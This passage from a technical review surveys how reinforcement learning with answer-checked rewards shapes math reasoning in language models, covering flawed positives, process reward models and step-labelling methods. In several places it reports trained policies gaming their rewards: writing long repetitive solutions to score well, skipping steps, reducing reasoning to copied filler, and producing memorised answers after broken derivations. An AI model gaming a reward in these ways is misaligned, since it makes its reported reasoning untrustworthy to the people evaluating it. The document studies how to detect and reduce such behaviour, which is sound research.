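The finding also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reported results under three rules: accept a solution if any check passes, if most do, or only if all do. They also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. A lenient judge could not easily have produced the gap. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 40 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. It would accept at least one 87% of the time, so leniency would tend to narrow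 the gap. The gap could be an artefact if the judge rejected sound but untidy solutions from the base model, but at K = 1,024 it would have to reject nearly all of them.

The measure may add little outside those two exams. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited it with the original judge prompt on problems in several languages. Allowing longer solutions changed Pass@64 by more than 50 points, but the difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero throughout. This could mean that every solved problem had at least one sound solution, or that the judge accepted any solution with a right answer.

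Some of the base model's advantage at large K is probably real. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the first groups sampled for such a problem contain no correct solution, training can commit the policy to a wrong approach before there is a correct one to reward, and the policy may then never find one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* shows that this loss is avoidable, reporting gains over Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models in both Pass@1 and Pass@256. But a teacher guided the policy on problems near or beyond its limit, so the new reasoning didn't come from answer checking alone.

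On balance, Wen and colleagues give good evidence that RLVR makes sound solutions to hard competition problems much more frequent. They don't refute the claim that the base model could already write those solutions, because a solution it writes once in 100,000 attempts would hardly ever appear in 1,024 attempts.

### How many right answers contain a flaw

A more direct approach is to count the flawed positives among solutions with right answers. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted them for three models before RLVR, and throughout an RLVR run that started from one of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the same model before and after training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B step by step.

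| Study | Solutions examined | Judge | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Three models before RLVR | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B during RLVR | Qwen3-32B | About 30% throughout |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RLVR | Claude | 26% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after RLVR, test problems | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% |
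| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B before further training | A language model, step by step | 50% |

The second and fourth rows seem to conflict, since both describe RLVR applied to the same model. They differ in training data and judge. Ding and colleagues also tracked the solutions the model wrote during training, while the 8% comes from test benchmarks.

The rate of flawed positives can also stay at 30% while a model's reasoning improves. As the model starts getting right answers to harder problems, where flawed positives are more common, this can offset a decline on the easier ones. Another result from Ding and colleagues fits this explanation. They used how often a model solved a problem as a stand-in for the stage of learning, and found that flawed positives were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved.

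Wen and colleagues saw a result in between, with sound reasoning rising slowly during their training run. After 180 steps, the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions to them still contained flawed reasoning.

The judges may account for much of the spread in the table. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too strict when detecting flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning), and mark solutions as flawed for trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. It is also debatable whether a solution is flawed if it corrects its own mistake. I therefore trust the direction of change within one study more than any single percentage.

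### Lowering the reward for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues first tried giving flawed positives (correct answers reached through unsound reasoning) the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 initially rose more slowly than under ordinary RLVR, but ended higher. They describe flawed positives as stepping stones. A policy that can't yet write a fully sound solution still learns from one that is mostly right, and early in training it may have nothing better to learn from.

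Their final method, FAPO, therefore uses a penalty whose effect changes as the policy improves. A sound solution with a right answer earns 1, a flawed positive 0, and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so flawed positives become more likely while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and less likely once that reverses. For example, a group with two sound solutions, three flawed positives and five wrong answers has a mean of −0.3, so a reward of 0 is above average. With five sound solutions, three flawed positives and two wrong answers, the mean is +0.3, and a reward of 0 is below average.

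With this reward, the share of flawed positives fell. Accuracy improved on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and solutions did not get longer. Training time rose by less than 20%. FAPO supplements the answer key with a 4-billion-parameter detector, trained on solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error. Qwen3-32B also judged the results, so some of the measured decline in flawed positives may reflect agreement with that model, though a manual check also found fewer unreliable solutions.

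How the step information enters the reward matters. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first detected error. The policy learned to skip uncertain steps, which left gaps in the argument, and progress stalled.

Ye and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they added the average score from a process reward model to the outcome reward. The policy wrote long, repetitive solutions that scored well. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for answer-only training. The gap was much larger with a small Llama model (15.7% against 23.6%).

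Their own method, PROF, uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on, while the reward still depends only on the answer. It samples more solutions than it needs and keeps those with right answers and the best average step scores. The version that did best with the 7B model also keeps those with wrong answers and the worst scores. It picks from the two groups separately to keep right and wrong answers as balanced as possible. The 7B model's average accuracy rose to 51.7%.

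The filter is only somewhat better than chance at removing flawed positives. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of them, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. By my arithmetic, this would reduce the flawed share from 26% to 18% among the solutions kept. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of right-answer solutions with PROF and 8% without it, a small difference for an automatic judge. Ye and colleagues also restarted a model from intermediate steps of right-answer solutions and found that PROF's steps led to right answers more often, but this measures how useful the steps are for reaching the answer, not whether they are valid.

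PROF requires a trained process reward model and extra sampling, but the reward model does not need to be very good. A weaker one with 1.5 billion parameters gave nearly the same accuracy. With equal total compute, PROF still scored almost two points higher than ordinary GRPO.

### Right answers that come from nowhere

Some flawed positives contain a step that doesn't follow from anything before it but happens to be right. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with outcome rewards. They sorted 131 flaws in its right-answer solutions into six kinds. The most common (34) was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Others included generalizing from a few cases, and coincidences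 like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which they call *miracle steps*, the model wrote several confused or disconnected steps and then suddenly produced the correct expression.

To see whether the model already had the answer, Mang and colleagues asked for it without any reasoning and looked at the 64 most probable replies. Across four benchmarks, these included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems. Random guessing would succeed on about 6% of AIME problems. The replies included the right answer for 83% of problems where miracle steps had occurred, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues think the model memorized many of these answers in pretraining and jumps to them when its derivation fails. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The model might instead be using features of a question it hasn't seen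 before to narrow down the possible answers.

Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these problems, four leading models of 2025 used flawed reasoning in between 14% (GPT-5) and 48% (o4-mini) of their correct answers. These rates don't represent ordinary use because the problems were selected this way.

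Their remedy replaces the answer check with a rubric, a list of what a sound solution to the particular problem must do. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and scored example solutions against them. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to score solutions this way from 0 to 10, and its score served as the reward. Compared with training on outcomes, this reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and unchecked operations from 232 to 113. On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one sound solution with a correct answer in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

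Errors that don't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips. The increase seems acceptable in exchange for fewer miracle steps, but it means that training partly replaced one kind of flaw with another.

Rubrics add far more supervision to the answer key than FAPO's detector does, because a stronger model has to specify what counts as a good solution to each problem. Mang and colleagues dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the key, so the method can't easily go beyond what Gemini can solve. Gemini also judged the final results. It had an F1 score of 0.90 at detecting flawed positives when checked against human annotators, and it showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The small reward model was less reliable,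 and 17.6% of the solutions it gave a perfect 10 were flawed.

### Credit for single steps

A single rubric score for the whole solution still gives every step the same credit. Xie and colleagues measured how often this credit is wrong. Their judge marked 350 of the 1,928 steps in solutions with right answers (18.2%) as incorrect, and 1,622 of the 3,252 steps in solutions with wrong answers (49.9%) as correct.

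These figures depend on a lenient judge, which assumed that all earlier steps were right when it graded each step. A judge that rejected anything derived from a mistake would find more bad steps in the right-answer solutions and fewer good ones in the wrong-answer solutions. The judge also approved every step of 18 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so it either made mistakes or saw incomplete solutions.

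One method ties each rubric item to the step it concerns. Each item describes a useful step, a common mistake or an especially good idea, and adds to or subtracts from the reward for that step. The method then compares each step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% over six benchmarks with this method, compared with 69.0% with an earlier method that gives one rubric score per solution and 67.3% with answer-only training (DAPO). Without the comparison between solutions, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model ended up writing its entire solution as one step.

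There is much less evidence that training improves reasoning than that it improves accuracy. Xie and colleagues report that their model got 14 right answers in a single pass through the 30 problems of AIME 2025, all with entirely correct steps. The untrained model also made no wrong steps in its right answers, but it had only four. With the earlier rubric method, two of the 12 right answers had flawed steps.

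They have stronger evidence of another side effect, repeated self-correction. Across 960 solutions, training with the whole-solution rubric score raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4. With step-level rewards, the average was 14.8. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for 16,000 problems, and another model judged every solution during training. On a sample of 664 rubric items, that judge agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether a solution satisfied the item and 81% of the time on which step the item concerned.

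### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

None of the measures so far show whether the model used what it wrote. Yu and colleagues, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the chain of thought short. They let the model write a full chain of T tokens and an answer. Then they keep only the first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between this probability and the one after the full chain:

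CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, with each treated as the bias of a coin. It is zero when they are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model is 95% sure of its answer from the first token, CIR is zero, and the chain seems to contribute nothing to the answer. If its confidence jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through, CIR is 0.36 (using base-2 logarithms).

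CIR depends on when the jump occurs. If the same jump comes after the first fifth of the chain, CIR is only 0.14, even though the reasoning mattered just as much. A model that solves a problem quickly and then checks its work at length will therefore have a fairly low CIR.

Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the chain. They delete every occurrence of the answer and give the rest to a stronger model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the stronger model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain ending in "24 − 5 =" still passes with the 19 deleted, but a vague plan to count the jars fails. The flawed positive that adds shelves to boxes also passes. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so a chain with wrong steps can score high on both.

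Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR finished below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it started reasoning. In matrix-manipulation puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the chain shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, and by the end its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

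CIR and SR improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where the gain was smaller, SR fell on 63% of tasks, probably because many of these puzzles don't require written reasoning. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. Direct answering did about 5 points better on average on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but training with reasoning did 18 points better on the other tasks.

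These results may not extend to large reasoning models. The models tested had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, had no earlier training in long reasoning, and could write only 1,024 tokens of it. The researchers also chose tasks on which the 3B model already had some success, which probably favoured tasks it could solve without writing out its reasoning. On the hardest problems in MATH, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Together, the results suggest that RLVR tends to produce reasoning that the model uses when the task requires it, but can let the reasoning deteriorate when the task doesn't.

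### Teaching or rewarding useful reasoning

The quality of the initial reasoning also matters. Tasks that began with low CIR or SR tended to end with low scores. For eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues trained a model before RLVR on a few worked explanations by o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given text word by word. The approximate scores after RLVR were as follows.

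| Worked explanations | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples helped considerably with SR, which suggests that the model could already write clearer reasoning but usually didn't. The gain in accuracy with larger sets is harder to interpret, because the explanations also showed the model how a stronger model solves the task. The method needs only a few dozen good explanations from a stronger model or a person.

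The alternative is to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Adding either one raised that score and generally the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into the chain so that the reader no longer needed it. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured SR after removing any paraphrase of the question, and still found an improvement.

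The CIR reward supplements answer-only supervision with the policy's own probabilities, computed at ten points in each chain, so it needs extra computation but no outside judgement. The SR reward needs a stronger model to read every solution during training, which took so many resources that the researchers halved the number of solutions per problem and couldn't repeat the SR runs. Neither reward contains information about how to solve the task, and neither reliably raised accuracy on tasks where the model initially had almost no success.

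## Estimating how much each step contributes to the answer

Answer labels can also be used to label individual steps, and these step labels can train a process reward model (PRM) without human annotators. Each method infers the step labels from an assumption about how steps affect the final answer, instead of checking the steps directly, and gives wrong labels where that assumption fails.

### Restarting a solution from each step

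The most direct method is to cut a solution off after a step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the answer is right. This is called Monte Carlo labelling because it relies on random samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Math-Shepherd* to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They define a good step as one with the potential to reach the right answer, so their labels estimate a step's value for the model that finishes the solutions, which they call the *completer*.

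If m of N continuations from a step end in the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

hard label = 1 if m ≥ 1, otherwise 0
soft label = m / N

Suppose a weak completer continues from the valid first step of the storeroom problem (2 shelves × 2 boxes = 4 boxes) and gets 4 × 6 wrong seven times in ten. If 3 of its 8 continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375, while the true value is 0.3. With only eight continuations, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.16, so 0.125 or 0.5 would not be surprising.

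The PRM gives each step a score r between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the cross-entropy between the scores and the labels y:

loss = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)], summed over the steps t.

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, which fit easily into ordinary language-model training. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes training on the exact percentages instead. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, the choice of label made little difference to the PRM.

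When the resulting PRM was used to select from 256 solutions for each problem by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 44.5% of the selected solutions on MATH were correct, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. Using the PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

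### Invalid steps that succeed and valid steps that fail

Monte Carlo labels can be high for invalid steps and low for valid ones. Given "4 × 6 = 26", a strong completer may recheck the product, write 24 and finish correctly, which gives the invalid step a label of 1. The step that adds shelves to boxes gets a label of 1 without any repair. If a weak completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a valid step, all eight continuations will fail in about two cases out of three, and the step will get a hard label of 0.

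Sampling more continuations makes hard labels less likely to reject a valid step but more likely to accept an invalid one. If a completer recovers from an invalid step one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, but they converge on step value, which equals validity only if the completer always succeeds after valid steps and never after invalid ones.

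Labels were also better when the completer was larger or had trained on the questions being labelled. Training on those questions can only help up to a point, because a completer that has memorized an answer may reach it from any step, however bad.

The method takes a lot of compute, since labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra rollouts. The PRMs it produces are also poor at finding errors. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data scores 28.9 on ProcessBench, while the same base model trained on human labels scores 56.5.

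On difficult problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts nearly all the correct solutions but misses most of the errors. Hard labels probably contribute to this leniency, since they mark a step as wrong only if every continuation fails.

### Correcting for the completer's ability

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where Monte Carlo labels go wrong. They used four completers to label the ProcessBench solutions, whose first errors are known, and measured how often each completer solved each question from scratch, a rate they call the completer's *self-confidence*. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions that the completer rarely solved. The more capable Qwen completer tended to place the first error too late on questions it usually solved, while a Llama completer did so on both easy and hard questions. On questions with high self-confidence,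 small errors in placement were more common than large ones.

SCAN therefore labels solutions only for questions that the completer can usually solve. If a solution reaches the right answer, SCAN labels every step as correct. If the answer is wrong, it runs eight continuations from each step in turn and stops at the first step from which all eight fail. The team reports that this uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

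The true error often lies slightly before the step where SCAN stops, so the two preceding steps get a softened label:

label = min(c / SC, 1),

where c is the share of successful continuations and SC is self-confidence. Earlier steps keep a label of 1. If the completer solves the question 75% of the time from scratch but succeeds in only 3 of 8 continuations, the label is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5, because the solution so far has halved its chances. For a completer that solves the question only half the time, the same 3 of 8 gives a label of 0.75. Training then uses the same cross-entropy loss as before.

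Ding, Shi and colleagues checked the procedure on ProcessBench, where the share of noisy labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen one. They then trained PRMs on SCAN's labels and compared them with PRMs that other researchers had trained from a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size, using Math-Shepherd or human labels. In the best-of-8 test, majority voting scored 68.7.

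| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 445,000 | 68.3 | 28.9 |
| Human | 264,000 | 69.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN, one 1.5B completer | 101,000 | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 70.1 | 59.1 |

Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer can match human labels on average, but they are weaker on hard problems. The PRM trained on the larger SCAN dataset scored higher than the one trained on human labels on GSM8K and MATH, tied with it on Omni-MATH, and scored lower on OlympiadBench (45.9 to 50.7). On the two harder sets, the SCAN-trained PRM wrongly found errors in about half of the correct solutions, compared with about one in seven for the PRM trained on human labels. In a sample of 60 errors, SCAN's PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

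SCAN also does not address flawed positives. It labels every step as valid in an accepted solution with the right answer. Running continuations from flawed steps in these solutions would rarely expose the errors, because the continuations tend to reach the right answer too. Ding, Shi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of Monte Carlo labelling in general.

### Watching for a drop in confidence

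A trained predictor can replace the continuations by learning from the outcomes of many similar solutions. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, trained a model f to predict after every step whether the solution would end in the right answer. The target y is 1 for every step of a right-answer solution and 0 for every step of a wrong-answer one, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = Σ (f_t − y)², summed over the steps t.

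Suppose a fraction p of the solutions that pass through some point end in the right answer. If the predictor outputs f at that point, its average loss there is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p. The predictor therefore estimates the value of a step under the policy that wrote the training solutions, much like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

AutoPSV turns these values into step labels by assuming that an invalid step causes a sudden loss of confidence. It calculates the relative change at each step,

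Δ = (f after the step − f before the step) / f before the step,

and treats the first step with a Δ of −0.5 or lower as the first error. That step and all later ones get a label of 0, and the steps before it get 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 counts as an error, because Δ is −0.63. A solution whose confidence slides from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.28, then 0.15 gets no error label at all, since it never loses half its confidence in one step.

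This rule detected arithmetic errors well, with an F1 score of 0.88. But the test counted as errors only equations whose two sides a program could evaluate and find unequal, so "2 shelves + 2 boxes = 4 boxes" would not count, because its arithmetic is correct. AutoPSV is older than ProcessBench, so its original experiments provide no score for locating other kinds of errors.

Lu and colleagues trained the predictor further on its own step labels and used it to pick one of five solutions. For solutions by Mixtral, an open model, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 76.0% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 16.9% on MATH. When a stronger Qwen model wrote the solutions, the improved predictor did slightly worse than majority voting on MATH (39.4% versus 40.1%).

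The gains are small, which makes sense because the step labels contain only what the outcome predictor had already estimated. A new model trained only on the relabelled data chose correct answers less often than the original predictor (71.4% versus 74.1% on GSM8K with Mixtral). Adding 7,000 problems without known answers helped more, raising Mixtral's GSM8K accuracy to 78.2%. Monte Carlo labelling can't use such problems because it has to check each continuation's answer against a known one.

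AutoPSV's main advantage is that it processes fewer tokens, about 273 to label a MATH solution compared with 21,626 for Monte Carlo labelling. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label were about equally good at choosing solutions.

The labelling rule fails on solutions that include a self-correction. If a solution contains "4 × 6 = 26" and then corrects it to 24, the predictor's confidence may fall at the mistake and recover at the correction, but AutoPSV would still label the correction and everything after it as wrong. It would also miss the step that adds shelves to boxes, because nothing in that step would lower the predictor's confidence.

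### The chance that a step is fatal

Predicting the outcome separately after each step does not guarantee that the scores fit together. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which defines the step scores so that they combine into the probability of a right answer. For each step, the model predicts h, the probability that this step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The assumption is that a solution ends in a wrong answer exactly when it contains such a fatal step. The probability of a right answer is therefore

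S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

where T is the number of steps. If a three-step solution has fatal probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1, then S = 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34. The reward for each step is log(1 − h), which gives −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11. These add up to log S, and the second step takes most of the blame.

The training loss depends on the outcome:

right answer: −log S
wrong answer: −log(1 − S) − log[h_z × (1 − h₁) … (1 − h_{z−1})]

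Here z is the position of the first fatal step. The last term rewards the model for placing the failure at z and not earlier. This term requires step labels, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues took from the Math-Shepherd data, so CRM still depends on continuations that others have already run.

Answer labels alone would not be enough, because they constrain only the product, S. S is the same whether a fatal probability of 0.6 falls on the first step or the last. Without the location term, accuracy at choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH problem fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of majority voting. With half of the location labels, accuracy reached 55.0%.

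When trained on all its labels, CRM scored slightly higher on this task than an ordinary PRM trained on the same data (54.6%). Its advantage was larger in beam search, where the scorer repeatedly chooses which unfinished solutions to continue. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and 100 samples, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH problems, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary PRM. The experiments did not include ProcessBench, so they give little direct evidence of how well CRM locates errors.

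CRM also worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. With the ordinary PRM, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high rewards while its accuracy fell. CRM's rewards are never positive, so a policy can't raise its total by adding steps. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also makes every reward zero or negative, and training on those rewards led to extremely short solutions. A policy trained with CRM alone reached 77.8% on MATH problems, slightly above the 76.2% from training with an answer checker. The CRM result still depended on the answer key, since the Math-Shepherd labels came from it.

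CRM treats a mistake that the solution later corrects as harmless. Because the final answer is right, the loss lowers h for every step, including the mistaken one. This fits CRM's definition of a fatal step, but it trains the scorer to approve an invalid step. Flawed positives that never correct their mistakes have the same effect.

### Learning which step to blame

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to locate errors from answer labels without any continuations. They assume that a solution reaches the right answer if and only if all its steps are valid. For each step, their model predicts the probability that the solution contains an error at or before that step. Because only the final answer is labeled, training has to combine these predictions into one for the whole solution.

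Using the highest p turned the PRM into an outcome reward model, although the choice seems natural because a single error makes the whole solution wrong. The model has the entire solution as input when it makes its last prediction, so it can fit the answer label there and ignore every earlier step. When Jia, Fang and colleagues tried this, the predictions for wrong-answer solutions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply.

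They use a weighted average instead, in which higher predictions get more weight:

P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

The loss is the cross-entropy between P and the answer label. A small α makes P close to the highest prediction, and a large one makes it close to the plain average. For three steps and α = 1, predictions of (0, 0, 1) give P = 0.58, while (0, 1, 1) gives 0.84 and (1, 1, 1) gives 1. On a wrong-answer solution, the model can therefore lower its loss by predicting errors in earlier steps as well as the last one. But on a right-answer solution, the loss is lowest when every p is 0. Steps that often appear in right-answer solutions should therefore end up with a low p, and steps that appear mostly in wrong ones with a high p.

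Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the loss on unlimited data is lowest when the model identifies every error correctly. The proof assumes a limit on how much more common any valid beginning of a solution can be in wrong-answer solutions than in right-answer ones. This assumption fails if the policy never solves a problem, because even a valid first step then appears only in wrong-answer solutions. So although the method doesn't use continuations, its labels still depend on what the policy can solve.

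Jia, Fang and colleagues compared several methods using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same set of problems. They included a log-ratio scorer, which computes step scores from the probabilities of two language models, and PQM, which learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The Best-of-N score is accuracy on MATH problems when a method chooses from 8, 32 or 64 solutions, averaged over three policies.

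| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | — | 50.2 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Log-ratio scorer | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 55.2 |

The weakest-link method had the best average on both tests, though the log-ratio scorer and PQM beat it on Omni-MATH. It also relied slightly on human step labels, because the researchers chose α = 1 based on its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They used the same part to set thresholds for PQM and the log-ratio scorer.

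SCAN's score of 29.1 is far below the 59.1 that its developers reported with the same base model. For the rerun, Jia, Fang and colleagues used an older completer and relabelled the Math-Shepherd solutions. They describe softening the labels near the first error, but don't mention restricting the data to questions the completer usually solves. The difference suggests that SCAN's success depends heavily on the completer and the choice of questions, so it is too early to conclude that the weakest-link method is better.

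The method did much better when the whole-solution labels reflected whether the reasoning was valid. In another experiment, a solution counted as correct only if human annotators had found no error in any step, and the model saw just this one label per solution. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the score of the same model trained on the individual step labels. This experiment used a different base model and different solutions, so the rise from 40.2 isn't due to the labels alone. But it does show that a model can learn which steps are wrong from whole-solution labels when those labels are accurate.

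Flawed positives make answer labels less accurate. To simulate them, Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in this dataset with flawed ones while keeping the "correct" label, and the score fell only to 62.0. That is encouraging, but on hard problems flawed positives can be much more common than 20%, and they can repeat the same mistake. If adding shelves to boxes usually leads to the right answer in the training data, the model will learn to treat that step as valid.

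Self-correction also violates the assumption, since a solution can contain an error, correct it, and still reach the right answer through valid reasoning. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest removing retracted claims before scoring, so that the PRM evaluates only the argument the solution still relies on. They have not tested this, and it would require a way to identify retracted claims.

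## Reading step scores from a model trained on whole solutions

Every method in the previous section trains a scorer to output a number for each step. An *implicit process reward model* is instead an ordinary language model trained on whole-solution labels. Its step scores come from comparing the probability it assigns to each step with the probability assigned by a copy without this training. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. It needs neither human step labels nor Monte Carlo continuations.

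### The log ratio

The method starts with two identical language models. One stays fixed as the *reference*, and training changes the other. The reward of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the trained and reference models' probabilities of writing y, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

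Many losses can train this reward. With cross-entropy, each solution has a label R, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = −R log σ(r(y)) − (1 − R) log[1 − σ(r(y))], with σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong:

loss = −log σ(r(y_right) − r(y_wrong)).

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. Stopping the sum after step t gives a score q_t for the solution so far, and the difference between two consecutive scores gives the reward for a single step:

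q_t − q_(t−1) = β log [π(s_t | earlier steps) / π_ref(s_t | earlier steps)].

Of the eight attempts at the storeroom problem, four start by multiplying shelves by boxes and four by adding them. One attempt in each group then writes 4 × 6 = 26. Suppose these attempts are typical of the reference model, and that training produces a model that writes only the six right solutions, in equal proportions.

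| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 boxes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 boxes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 jars | 0.75 | 1 | +0.29β |
| 4 × 6 = 26 jars | 0.25 | 0 | −∞ |

The log ratio identifies the incorrect product without step labels, but it gives the valid and invalid openings the same reward. In this idealized case, the ratio for a step is the value after the step divided by the value before it, so the reward measures progress towards a right answer.

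### An identity that holds for any two models

The main theoretical result of Yuan and colleagues is that

q_t = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the average E_ref is over the ways the reference model might finish the solution after step t. They conclude that the score of an unfinished solution is an expected outcome reward, and that a PRM therefore comes free with an outcome reward model of this form.

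A small example confirms the identity. Suppose a step has probability 0.4 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference. Only two endings can follow it, one right and one wrong. The trained model gives the right ending probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5.

| Ending | Trained model, step and ending | Reference, step and ending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 3.6 |
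| Wrong | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.4 |

The ratio in the last column is exp(r/β). Its average under the reference is 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2, so the right-hand side is β ln 2. The left-hand side is β ln(0.4/0.2), also β ln 2.

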